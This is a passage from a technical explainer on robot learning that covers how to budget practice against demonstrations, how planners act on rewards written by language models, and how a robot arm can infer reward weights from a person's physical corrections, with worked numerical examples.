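| Data before practice | 804 demonstrations for eight tasks | 20–30 demonstrations per task | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks, then demonstrations of the target task |
| Practice | 7,002 attempts in 84.8 hours for eight tasks | 1–2.5 hours per task | 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes |
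| Human work during practice | Judging success, resetting | Taking over when needed | Judging success, resetting, taking over in some attempts |
| Reported success | 100% on all eight tasks | Nearly perfect on most tasks | Above 90% except on varied laundry |

The success rates don't rank the methods, because the tasks and the definitions of success differ.

### Choosing what to practise

A long task succeeds only if every part of it does. If the parts succeed independently with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the whole succeeds with probability

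$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds at each of four subtasks 95 per cent of the time and at a fifth 40 per cent of the time. It then completes the whole task 33 per cent of the time. Perfecting the first four subtasks raises this only to 40 per cent, but improving the fifth to 80 per cent raises it to 65 per cent. If the robot were rewarded only for finishing the whole task, most attempts would receive no reward, including many in which the fifth subtask succeeded.

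Su, Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning in a method called PARTS (*From Pretraining to Proficiency*, 2026). A person identifies the weak subtasks. The pretrained policy stays frozen and runs the whole task, and a small *residual policy* adds a bounded correction to its commands during each weak subtask. Each weak subtask has its own success signal, so the residual policy can learn from every attempt at it. With tens of minutes of practice per task on average, success on the complete task rose from 32 to 61 per cent on a two-armed robot and from 50 to 95 per cent on a single arm.

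The robot may need to practice an earlier subtask than the one that visibly fails. For example, if it picks up an earbud at a bad angle, it will fail to insert it, so it needs to practice the grasp. Su and colleagues therefore define success at the earlier step as leaving the object ready for the next step.

The subtask most worth practising also changes as the robot improves, so a list of weak subtasks drawn up at the start can soon go out of date. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot takes out a jar, opens it and puts a sausage inside. The first round of training reduced failures to grasp the jar, and the second reduced failures to open the lid. Each time, failures at later steps became more frequent because more attempts got that far.

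*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a method that chooses among whole tasks and reduces the need for resets. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the scene as the robot left it and selects a feasible task from a fixed library, favouring tasks with low recent success. If the robot has just put a block in a bowl, it might next practise taking the block out. Across eight real tasks, the human-judged success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

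However, favouring the weakest skill can waste time. Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule as a baseline in *Deliberate Practice* and warn that it may select skills that are irrelevant to the goal or too hard to learn in the time available. Their method plans the whole practice period in advance. It predicts how reliable each skill would become after a given number of attempts, then divides the attempts among the skills to maximise expected task reward.

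A small example shows the benefit of planning practice more than one episode ahead. A short task needs one skill and earns a reward of 1, and a longer task needs two other skills and earns 4. Each skill works 10 per cent of the time and improves by 10 percentage points per practice episode, and the robot has 20 episodes. Practising the short task once raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. Practising either skill of the long task once raises that task's expected reward only from 0.04 to 0.08 (0.2 × 0.1 × 4). A method that looks one episode ahead therefore practises the short task until it is perfect, after nine episodes, and gains nothing from the other eleven. Nine episodes on each skill of the long task would have raised that task's expected reward to 4.

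Looking ahead favours the ambitious task only when the practice budget is large enough. With these numbers, the short task is better for budgets of up to six episodes, the two are equal at seven, and the long task is better from eight. A real robot behaved the same way when Vats and colleagues gave it a choice of breakfasts. With a budget of 30 episodes, it practised starting a toaster, for a reward of 1, and with 60 it practised opening and closing a microwave to make oatmeal, for a reward of 2.

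The plan depends on the predicted learning rate. Suppose that, in the small example, the robot predicts a gain of 10 percentage points per episode but gains only 2. It practises each of the long task's two skills for ten episodes, which brings both to 30 per cent and gives the long task an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.36. Spending all 20 episodes on the short task would have brought it to 50 per cent, for an expected reward of 0.5. If the robot instead predicts a gain of 2 points but would gain 10, it chooses the short task and ends with a reward of 1 instead of 4.

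Vats and colleagues update the predicted rate during practice by averaging in the improvement they observe. This can correct a wrong forecast, but the robot can't recover the episodes it has already used. The observations are also rough, because each round of practice on the real robot tries only six settings of a skill, so one lucky attempt changes the measured success rate by 17 percentage points. Vats and colleagues suggest cautious initial estimates as one remedy. These lower the risk of unfinished skills but raise the risk of settling for the easier task.

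### The budget for an hour of practice

Practice most visibly uses robot hours, but human time is often scarcer. In RL-100, a demonstration took 56 seconds on average and a practice attempt 44 seconds. If a person stands beside the robot throughout, an attempt takes nearly as much of their time as a demonstration. If the person were needed only to judge and reset, at 10 seconds per attempt, the 7,002 attempts would still have taken 19 hours of human work, more than the 12.5 hours spent on demonstrations. The two totals would be equal at 6.4 seconds per attempt.

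Most of the saving therefore has to come from automating the judging and the resets, or from having one person supervise several robots. In PARTS, AI coding agents wrote programs that decide when a residual policy takes over, whether an attempt succeeded and how to restore the scene. People still checked the success labels on the earbud task and stepped in when the robot couldn't reset the objects itself. Lei and colleagues and Amin and colleagues both list resets among the work still to be automated.

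Breakage is harder to quantify, and engineers mostly try to prevent it by restricting what the robot may try. Luo and colleagues limit how hard the low-level controller can press. Vats and colleagues bound the stiffness settings and reward the robot for using as little force as the job allows, and Su and colleagues cap the size of each residual correction. Such limits also rule out some solutions. If the best way to close a stiff microwave door needs more force than the bound permits, the robot cannot learn it through practice.

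The success signal has to be most accurate early on, when successes are rare. Suppose a classifier recognises every success but also marks 5 per cent of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, 45 of the 145 attempts marked as successes are really failures, or 31 per cent. Once the robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000, only 5 of 905 are. An operator's judgement is therefore more useful early in practice than later, unless the policy learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which becomes more likely as practice continues.

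### When another demonstration is worth more

A robot that almost never succeeds learns very little from practice. At a success rate of 1 per cent and 44 seconds per attempt, it succeeds about once every 73 minutes, while a person can demonstrate a success in a minute. RL-100, HIL-SERL and PARTS all begin with demonstrations for this reason. The benefit of adding demonstrations eventually levels off, as it did for ACT after about 100 in Cowling's experiment.

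Past that point, the robot's own successes can be better training data than more human demonstrations. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, compared the two on 18 long household tasks in simulation. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained policy on equal numbers of samples. Four fifths of the samples were the same human demonstrations for every copy, and only the source of the remaining fifth differed. The pretrained policy succeeded in 47.4 per cent of attempts. Fine-tuning with more human demonstrations added 2.0 points, and fine-tuning with the policy's own successes added 4.5.

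A third source, attempts guided by a vision-language model, did better than both. Tao and colleagues had found that the policy often stalled halfway through a task even though it could perform the next step when instructed to. In 97 per cent of continuations from such a state, it made no further progress. They used a vision-language model to name the next step from camera images, kept the attempts that then succeeded, and trained the policy on them with only the original instruction. This added 9.4 points, or 11.9 when the model was given a description of the scene instead of images. In the final test, the policy ran without the vision-language model.

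The comparison is limited as evidence of how much work each method takes. It equalises training samples, not hours of work, and the policy had already learned from human demonstrations of the same kind, so more of them had less to add. The policy also already knew the individual movements. If the robot had never learned to turn a stove knob, naming that step would not have helped, but a demonstration might have.

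Where a demonstration starts also matters. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark that records the step at which each attempt breaks down, notes that full-length demonstrations consist mostly of later stages that the failing policy almost never reaches. It recommends starting demonstrations from the states where attempts stop, and from slightly disturbed versions of those states. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) gets such examples from a separate skill that takes over where the policy stopped. The policy then trains on the successful repair, but not on the actions that led to the failure. An operator who takes over in HIL-SERL provides the same kind of example, so ten minutes of corrections at the point of failure may help more than ten minutes of complete demonstrations.

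Demonstrations of other tasks can also help with recovery. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a policy that had no recovery examples in its training data but often retried after a mistake, sometimes with the other arm. The same team's earlier single-task policies made no attempt to recover, and a policy for 50 tasks made only hesitant attempts. The team credits the wider range of actions and situations in the data, although other changes between the systems may have contributed. If the team is right, an hour of demonstrating a new task might improve a robot's recovery more than another hour of demonstrating the task it keeps failing.

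## How does a planning robot act on a new reward at once?

A planning robot can act on a revised reward without training, because it repeatedly compares possible movements during the task. Most robots that plan this way use model predictive control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, traces the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s, where processes changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up. Robots can now solve the same kind of problem tens or hundreds of times a second.

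### One planning cycle

Each cycle starts with a reading of the current state *s₀*. The controller generates candidate action sequences that cover a short period ahead, called the *horizon*. A model *f* predicts the states that each sequence would produce, and the reward function scores them. The controller is looking for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_\theta(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

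where *H* is the number of steps in the horizon and θ stands for the reward's weights. The robot executes the first action or first few actions of the result, reads the state again and starts a new cycle.

The weights θ appear in the reward but not in the model, which only describes how the arm and the objects move. If someone changes θ between two cycles, the next search uses the new weights with the same model. The planner handles the change the same way whether it came from a push on the arm, a slider or a sentence.

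Planners differ in how they turn scored candidates into a movement. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) compares the common sampling methods. Predictive sampling keeps the single best candidate. The cross-entropy method selects a group of good candidates, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the candidates, giving candidate *k*, with cost *Jₖ*, a share proportional to

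$$\exp\!\big(-(J_k - J_{\min})/\lambda\big).$$

A small λ concentrates the average on the best-scoring candidates. If the candidates are the three paths across the table, with λ = 0.1 and a laptop weight of 0.2, the direct path A gets 59 per cent of the total, path C over the corner 36 per cent and the detour B 5 per cent. If the laptop weight rises to 1, the shares in the next cycle are 1 per cent for A, 37 per cent for C and 62 per cent for B. A real controller averages many more candidates, which usually differ much less than these three.

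In each planning cycle, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, simulate 1,000 candidate plans, each 1.2 seconds long, for a total of 20 minutes of simulated movement. The arm executes only the first 0.08 seconds of the chosen plan before the controller searches again.

### Language to Rewards

Someone still has to turn a request into weights and targets. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave this job to a language model. Their system, from Google DeepMind, is the starting point for most of the later work on language-written costs. Its reward has the form

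$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big).$$

Each *rᵢ* is a *residual*, the gap between a measured quantity and its target ψᵢ. The function *nᵢ* turns the gap into a penalty, here by squaring it, and *wᵢ* is the weight. For a four-legged robot, the quantities include the torso's height and tilt, its speed, and the position of each foot. Engineers wrote these terms in advance. The language model sets the targets and can turn off a term by giving it zero weight.

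GPT-4 sets the reward in two stages. First, a "motion descriptor" fills in a plain-English template with details such as how many metres to lift the front right foot. A "reward coder" then translates this description into calls to a small set of functions that set the reward's parameters. The MuJoCo MPC software, which plans with the MuJoCo physics simulator, searches for movements that score well under that reward.

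In one test task, the user asks the robot to lift its front right paw and then adds, "Lift it even higher." The descriptor writes a larger number in the line for that foot, and the coder passes it on as the new lift height. Suppose the target rises from 0.10 to 0.20 metres. The foot's height has a default weight of 2, so a paw that stays at 0.10 metres now incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 at every step instead of none. If raising the paw tilts the torso by 0.05 radians, the tilt adds only 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015. Candidates that raise the paw therefore score better, and the robot lifts it in the following cycles until a little more height would add more to the tilt penalty than it would take off the height penalty.

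The same mechanism can reverse an action. In a longer example, a simulated hand puts an apple in a drawer. For "Open the drawer", the generated code sets the drawer's target to 1 (open), and for "Now close the drawer" it sets the target to 0. Both programs also reward bringing the palm to the handle. Nobody had programmed or trained a closing skill. The planner found a pushing movement by searching for movements that reduced the new penalty.

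The distance to the handle matters because the planner's horizon is short. When Yu and colleagues removed the descriptor, the coder often rewarded only the drawer being open. With that reward, if no candidate plan reaches the handle within the horizon, they all leave the drawer equally shut, and the reward doesn't favor plans that move toward the handle.

Yu and colleagues tested nine tasks on the simulated quadruped and eight on a simulated arm with a 20-jointed hand. They report that the system reliably handled 90 per cent of the 17 tasks, against 50 per cent for a baseline in which the language model called fixed skills, such as walking at a given speed or closing the hand. A task appears to count towards these totals if the best of several generated programs succeeds, which is more generous than judging the first program a user would get. Yu and colleagues also chose the baseline's skills,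 and a richer set would probably have raised its score.

The system pushed and grasped objects on a real arm, but the paper gives no success rate. MuJoCo MPC often produced movements too fast for the hardware. It was optimising the reward correctly, but the reward did not account for the motors' limits, so Yu and colleagues added a term that penalised high speeds and abrupt handling.

### Language models beside a running controller

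By 2025, people could edit the reward of a real legged robot while it moved. Zhang, Howell and colleagues built an interface with controls for the cost weights and goal positions (*Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, 2025). They used it on quadrupeds, one of which walked on its hind legs, and on a full-sized humanoid. At each update, the planner improves its previous solution once instead of searching until the solution stops changing. On the quadruped, this takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the system delivers a new plan 50 times a second. In 2024, Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues used a sampling planner to make a real legged robot climb a box about as high as itself (*Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control*).

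A language model takes much longer than 20 milliseconds to answer, so designers keep it outside the planning loop. In *CoRAL*, by Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), the joint controller runs 1,000 times a second, an MPPI planner 10 times a second, and the language model about once a second. The planner keeps using the existing cost for about ten cycles while the language model revises it. The model can write new cost terms as well as change weights, and it can divide a task into stages with a different cost for each. Language to Rewards, by contrast, needed a new instruction to change its reward partway through a task.

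Systems for vehicles usually let the language model adjust only existing parameters. In *RobotxR1* (2025), the model can change a robot car's cost weights and speed limits in response to instructions. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), the settings stay in force until new guidance arrives. This keeps the controller running if the language model is slow, but a setting meant for stairs may still apply on flat ground.

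Cicek and colleagues found that their language model occasionally weighted one reward term 1,000 times as heavily as another, so the planner effectively ignored the lighter one. They asked the model to justify each weight and usually to keep it between 0.1 and 10. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) have the model choose whole-number weights from 1 to 10, which their software rescales. A passenger who says "Please be quick" sees a plain-language description of the proposed change and must confirm it before it takes effect. The model can't alter a very large penalty on paths whose predicted collision risk exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested the system only in simulation.

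*CoRAL* reports success rates on a real arm, and its simulated tests include costs designed by a human expert and a version of Language to Rewards. Each entry in the table is the number of successes in 10 attempts.

| Task | Language to Rewards, simulated | Expert's staged costs, simulated | CoRAL, simulated | CoRAL, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cutting board, then pick it up | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
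| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with constant force | 5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Flip a box | 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

All the methods do well at picking things up. Their results differ on tasks that depend on friction and force, where revising the cost and the model during the attempt helps *CoRAL* most. With revision disabled, its score on the cutting board fell to 0. The real-arm results benefited from a motion-capture system, which Cicek and colleagues used to locate the objects instead of the camera-based tracker they used in simulation.

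Lu and colleagues' system revises the cost function before the robot moves. A vision-language model writes a staged cost program, a planner tries it in a simulated copy of the scene, and the language model corrects the program using a record of the failure. The first programs, after one self-review, succeeded in 26 of 40 simulated trials. Up to two rounds of correction raised this to 36, and up to five rounds to 39. In one failure, the planner immediately acted on a new cost whose last stage still rewarded the robot for holding an eraser it was supposed to put down, so the robot never let go.

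The programs stayed fixed once they were in use on the real arm. They succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 per cent) with the objects moved from their original positions. Lu and colleagues selected only programs that had worked in simulation, so this figure measures how well those programs transfer to the real arm, not how likely a new instruction is to work. In their own simulated comparison, their system succeeded in 90 per cent of trials and Language to Rewards in 27.5 per cent. Both this comparison and the one in *CoRAL* come from developers of a competing method, on tasks that suit their method.

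### Planning in a learned world model

The robot-arm planners described so far need a simulator that contains the shape, weight and friction of every object. A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC. A frozen video network converts each camera image into a grid of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video with no rewards or task labels, predicts how those numbers change after an action.

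The user supplies the goal as a photograph. The planner looks for the actions *a* that minimise

$$\lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1,$$

where *z* is the summary of the current image, *s* the gripper's position, *P* the predicted summary and *z*₍goal₎ the summary of the photograph. A new photograph gives the robot a new objective without retraining.

V-JEPA 2-AC ran on arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. In 20 attempts with each object, it picked up and placed a cup 80 per cent of the time and a box 65 per cent. A policy cloned from demonstrations managed 15 per cent with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. When it only had to grasp the object, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 65 per cent of the time with the cup and 25 per cent with the box. The box's rate was lower for grasping alone than for picking up and placing, which also requires a grasp, and this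 suggests that the rates are rough.

Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. A pick-and-place task has 18 actions, so planning alone takes nearly five minutes, and the arm stands still between moves. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, planning took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates. These robots respond to a new goal within the current task, but they are far too slow to turn a moving cup away from a laptop.

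The photograph also limits what a person can ask for. It can show the cup on the far side of the table, but not that spending one second less above the laptop is worth half a metre of extra travel. To apply that trade-off, the planner would need a way to compute time above the laptop from the predicted numbers. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains the same kind of predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations, which may improve the predictions but does not by itself shorten the search or provide a way to compute that time.

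### Where planning on a new reward goes wrong

**A new reward may lead the robot into situations its model predicts wrongly.** If a person raises the weight on speed while the arm is carrying the full cup, the planner will choose sharper turns. If its model treats the cup and its contents as one rigid object, it will predict no spill. This error did not show under the old reward because the arm moved slowly. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with a 3D-printed cup. Their planner predicted a firm grip, but the cup slipped on the real robot. They suspect that the language model's friction estimates were far off. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the engineers limited each action to about 13 centimetres because the training recordings contained few larger movements.

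In a simulated cutting-board task, errors in object position mattered more than errors in weight and friction. *CoRAL* succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with its initial guesses for weight and friction, and in 5 when it corrected them during the task. Supplying the true weight and friction did no better than those corrections, but supplying the true object positions raised the number of successes to 7. Cicek and colleagues explain that replanning can compensate when an object moves less than expected, whereas a position error gives every new plan the wrong starting point.

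**A short horizon leaves out delayed effects.** On path A, the cup reaches the laptop after 0.6 seconds. A planner with a horizon of 0.7 seconds counts only 0.1 seconds of exposure, a penalty of 0.1 at a laptop weight of 1. Suppose the planner also penalizes the distance remaining at the end of the horizon, and veering aside would leave the cup 0.12 metres farther from its destination. Going straight then looks better by 0.02, although it is worse by 0.40 over the whole carry. The planner will count more of the exposure in later cycles, but by then the detour is longer.

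As the horizon gets longer, a learned model's errors accumulate because it predicts from its own predictions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10 billion of ten steps. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore needs three photographs for pick-and-place, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. Another remedy is to add a value function at the end of the horizon, though one learned under the old reward will be out of date.

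**The search can also get stuck near the old plan.** To save time, Lu and colleagues' controller draws its candidates around the previous solution. Suppose that solution runs straight across the middle of the laptop, parallel to two of its sides. Shifting the path 5 centimetres sideways makes it longer without reducing the exposure, so every nearby candidate scores worse than the current plan. The planner may keep crossing the laptop even at a weight where the detour is clearly better. Drawing candidates more widely helps, but the same number of candidates then covers the possibilities more sparsely.

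A hint about where to search can help more. Cicek and colleagues had the language model suggest where the arm should touch a box to flip it against a wall. The robot needed 32 control steps with the suggestion and 199 without it. The cost function was otherwise the same, so the difference came from the search.

**Contact is slow to simulate accurately.** When a foot or gripper touches something, the simulator must compute forces that change abruptly. MuJoCo simplifies the calculation by letting objects sink into each other slightly. With its default settings, the simulated feet of Zhang and colleagues' quadruped slipped unrealistically, which produced jerky commands. A stricter setting fixed the problem but doubled the time per planning step from about 10 to 20 milliseconds, which was still fast enough for walking. Lu and colleagues use a fast version of MuJoCo to compare candidates and a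 slightly more accurate one to test the finished program. Both versions treat objects as rigid, so neither can predict how a soft object will deform in the gripper.

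## How does a robot infer a new reward from a person's corrections?

The planners in the last section needed someone to express the new reward in words, code or a photograph, but a person standing beside a robot arm often just pushes it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), the paper behind the Robohub article mentioned earlier, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues showed how a robot can turn that push into new reward weights while it is still carrying the cup. The final update takes one line of arithmetic, but it depends on a series of approximations, and much of the later work on corrections fixes one of them.

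In the method described here, a person's push on the robot changes the reward, and a planner then finds a new path. Many current systems instead leave the reward unchanged. HIL-SERL and RECAP, for example, use an operator's interventions as training data for the policy.

### A push as evidence about hidden weights

The person knows the weights θ that the robot should use, but the robot doesn't. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat θ as a hidden part of the state. This makes the task a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the robot must act without seeing the full state. Each push from the person is an observation that gives the robot information about θ.

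To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of why people push. The model assumes that they choose helpful pushes more often than unhelpful ones:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \theta) \propto e^{\,Q(x,\; u_R + u_H;\; \theta)}$$

Here *x* is the robot's state, *u_R* the torque the robot applies, and *u_H* the torque the person adds. *Q* is the total reward that would follow if the robot took the combined action now and behaved perfectly afterwards.

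Suppose the person can either push the cup away from the laptop or leave it alone. Pushing raises *Q* by 2 if the laptop matters to them and lowers it by 2 if it doesn't. Under the model, the probability of a push is 88 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. If the robot initially thought the two cases equally likely, it would be 88 per cent sure after one push that the laptop matters.

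An exact solution would both update this belief and work out when a movement is worth making just to learn from the person's reaction. Such solutions are far too slow for a moving arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps.

The first simplification is to assume that the robot will learn the reward parameters θ completely at the next time step. This assumption is false, but it separates planning from learning. The robot plans with its current belief about θ and updates that belief when someone pushes the robot. The drawback is that the robot never moves to find out what the person wants.

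The robot also keeps only its best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value, so it can no longer distinguish a well-supported weight from a guess.

Finally, the method plans whole paths instead of working out the best action for every state. A trajectory optimiser finds the best path under the current weights, and an impedance controller follows it. This allows fast replanning, but the method handles timing preferences poorly, such as wanting the arm to slow down near the end.

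Losey and colleagues tested how much these simplifications reduce performance in a flat simulated world with only two possible objectives. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour. When the simulated person followed the model above, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a fuller solution that kept only the first simplification. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the first simplification, because both methods use it.

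### From the push to an intended path

The formula for *Q* is still too expensive to evaluate for every candidate θ. The robot instead guesses which whole path the person had in mind. It takes its own planned path ξ_R and bends it in the direction of the push:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

*U_H* contains the push at the current time step and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix *A* sets the shape of the bend by linking each point on the path to its neighbours.

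Take a path with three movable points between a fixed start and a fixed end. If *A* penalises differences between neighbouring points, it and its inverse are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A push of strength 1 on the middle point, with μ equal to 0.2 metres, moves that point by 20 centimetres and each neighbour by 10. Without *A*, only the middle point would move sideways, leaving a spike in the path.

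The intended path is a guess that depends on μ and *A*, which the engineers choose. Someone who pushes the arm 20 centimetres may have wanted it to move 40, or may have wanted to change the path only at that spot.

The robot could adopt the path bent by the person's correction as its new plan, or it could learn a new reward from the correction. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. Bending changed the path only locally, so the person had to correct it repeatedly. The learning robot replanned the whole path after each correction, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop without help.

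### From the intended path to new weights

The robot now needs the probability that a person with weights θ would have intended ξ_H. As before, the model assumes that people favour paths with a high reward, and it subtracts a penalty for departing far from the robot's plan:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) = \frac{e^{\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}}{\int e^{\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) - \lambda\lVert \xi - \xi_R\rVert^2}\, d\xi}$$

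Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path, such as its length and the seconds above the laptop, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The integral in the denominator runs over every path that the person could have wanted, which makes it impractical to compute. Bajcsy and colleagues estimate it from the robot's current path alone, by a technique known as Laplace's method:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx e^{\,\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)) - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}$$

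This compares the intended path with the current one and ignores all the others. As a result, the formula has no natural stopping point. If a larger laptop weight explains the push well, an even larger one explains it better. Something else has to hold the weights back, and here it is a *prior*, an initial belief that the right weights are probably near the starting weights θ₀:

$$P(\theta) = e^{-\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2 / 2\alpha}$$

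One more assumption is that, given θ, each push is independent of the others. The robot can then multiply their probabilities. After taking logarithms, it looks for the θ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H^{\tau}) - \Phi(\xi_R^{\tau})\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The penalty with λ has dropped out because it doesn't contain θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α times the sum of the feature differences, so each new push adds one term:

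$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H^{t}) - \Phi(\xi_R^{t})\big)$$

If the intended path has more of some feature than the planned one, that feature's weight goes up. The step size α started out as the spread of the prior, so a small α means the robot gives its initial weights more credence and changes them slowly. Older methods use nearly the same rule to improve a robot's next attempt, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived theirs from the problem of reacting to a push and applied it within the current task.

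After each update, the optimiser replans from the original start of the path, even though the arm is already partway along. A person who has moved the arm off its plan therefore feels it pull back, and can tell by touch whether the plan has changed. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist the person's hand.

### The cup pushed off path A

In the cup example the weights belong to a cost, so the sign flips and the robot subtracts the feature change. It starts with a weight of 1 on length and 0.2 on laptop exposure, and it is following path A, which is 1.0 metre long with 0.8 seconds above the laptop. Suppose a push bends this into path B, with 1.4 metres and no exposure. The feature change is (0.4, −0.8), and with a step size of 0.5 the new weights are

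$$(1,\ 0.2) - 0.5 \times (0.4,\ -0.8) = (0.8,\ 0.6).$$

Path A's total penalty is now 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, and path B's is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so the robot switches to B.

The weight on length has also fallen, from 1 to 0.8, though nobody intended this. The person accepted a longer path to avoid the laptop, but the update changed the weight as if they had wanted the extra length. This can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the laptop. Suppose the robot also applies a penalty of 0.9 for each second spent close to a person's face, and on another carrying task a detour of 1 metre would avoid one such second. Before the push, the detour would have added a penalty of 1 and removed one of 0.9, so the robot would have gone straight. After the push, the detour adds only 0.8, so the robot takes it.

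Losey and colleagues proposed updating only one feature's weight per correction. In principle, the robot would calculate how increasing each weight would change the best path, then pick the weight whose effect most resembles the person's change. This calculation takes too long to do during a push, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates the weight of whichever feature changed the most. In the cup example that feature is exposure, and the weights become (1, 0.6). Path A then has a cost of 1.48 and path B a cost of 1.40, so the robot still switches to path B.

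Which feature changed the most depends on the units. If length is measured in centimetres, it changed by 40 and the exposure by 0.8, so the robot would update the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling all the features to the same sensitivity.

Updating one weight at a time can also be slower. Suppose the robot can also take path C, which is 1.15 metres long and passes over the laptop's corner for 0.3 seconds. C scores better than path B under both sets of new weights, so the person has to push again, from C to B. The all-at-once rule then moves the weights to about (0.68, 0.75), and B wins. The one-at-a-time rule gives (1, 0.75), under which C still scores slightly better, and the person has to push a third time. The all-at-once rule was wrong to lower the length weight, but in this case doing so brought the robot to the right path sooner.

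### What happened when people pushed real arms

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm. The arm carried a cup at an angle that would spill its contents in one task, too high above a table in another, and over a laptop in a third. Participants first saw the path the robot was supposed to follow, then tried to make it follow that path with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled robot that yielded to pushes but never changed its plan.

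Learning significantly reduced the participants' total effort, the time they spent touching the arm, and the cost of the path the arm followed. The survey afterwards used seven-point scales, on which higher numbers are better.

| Survey scale | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood the task | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
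| Its responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its responses were unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are significant, but the last two are not. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode". People can easily understand a robot that always returns to its old path, even when it is wrong, but they can't see a weight update until the arm moves differently.

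The study's conditions favoured the method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers chose the objective instead of letting people follow their own preferences. In each task, the robot already had the relevant feature and needed to learn only one weight, so a correction could not unintentionally change a second weight.

Losey and colleagues tested that problem with twelve more people, who taught the arm about the cup's angle and its height above the table. When both weights were wrong at the start, the one-at-a-time rule ended closer to the right weights than the all-at-once rule. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the angle weight, which was already right, but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants noticed that they had less to undo, but they didn't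 push for less time or with less force.

Results in simulation were similar. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules behaved identically. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident, the all-at-once robot needed correction in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

### Keeping track of what the robot is unsure about

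Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, restored some of what the single best estimate had thrown away. They used a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, which stores an uncertainty alongside each estimate. The update looks the same as before, except that a matrix *K* replaces the step size:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + K^{t}\big(\Phi(\xi_H^{t}) - \Phi(\xi_R^{t})\big)$$

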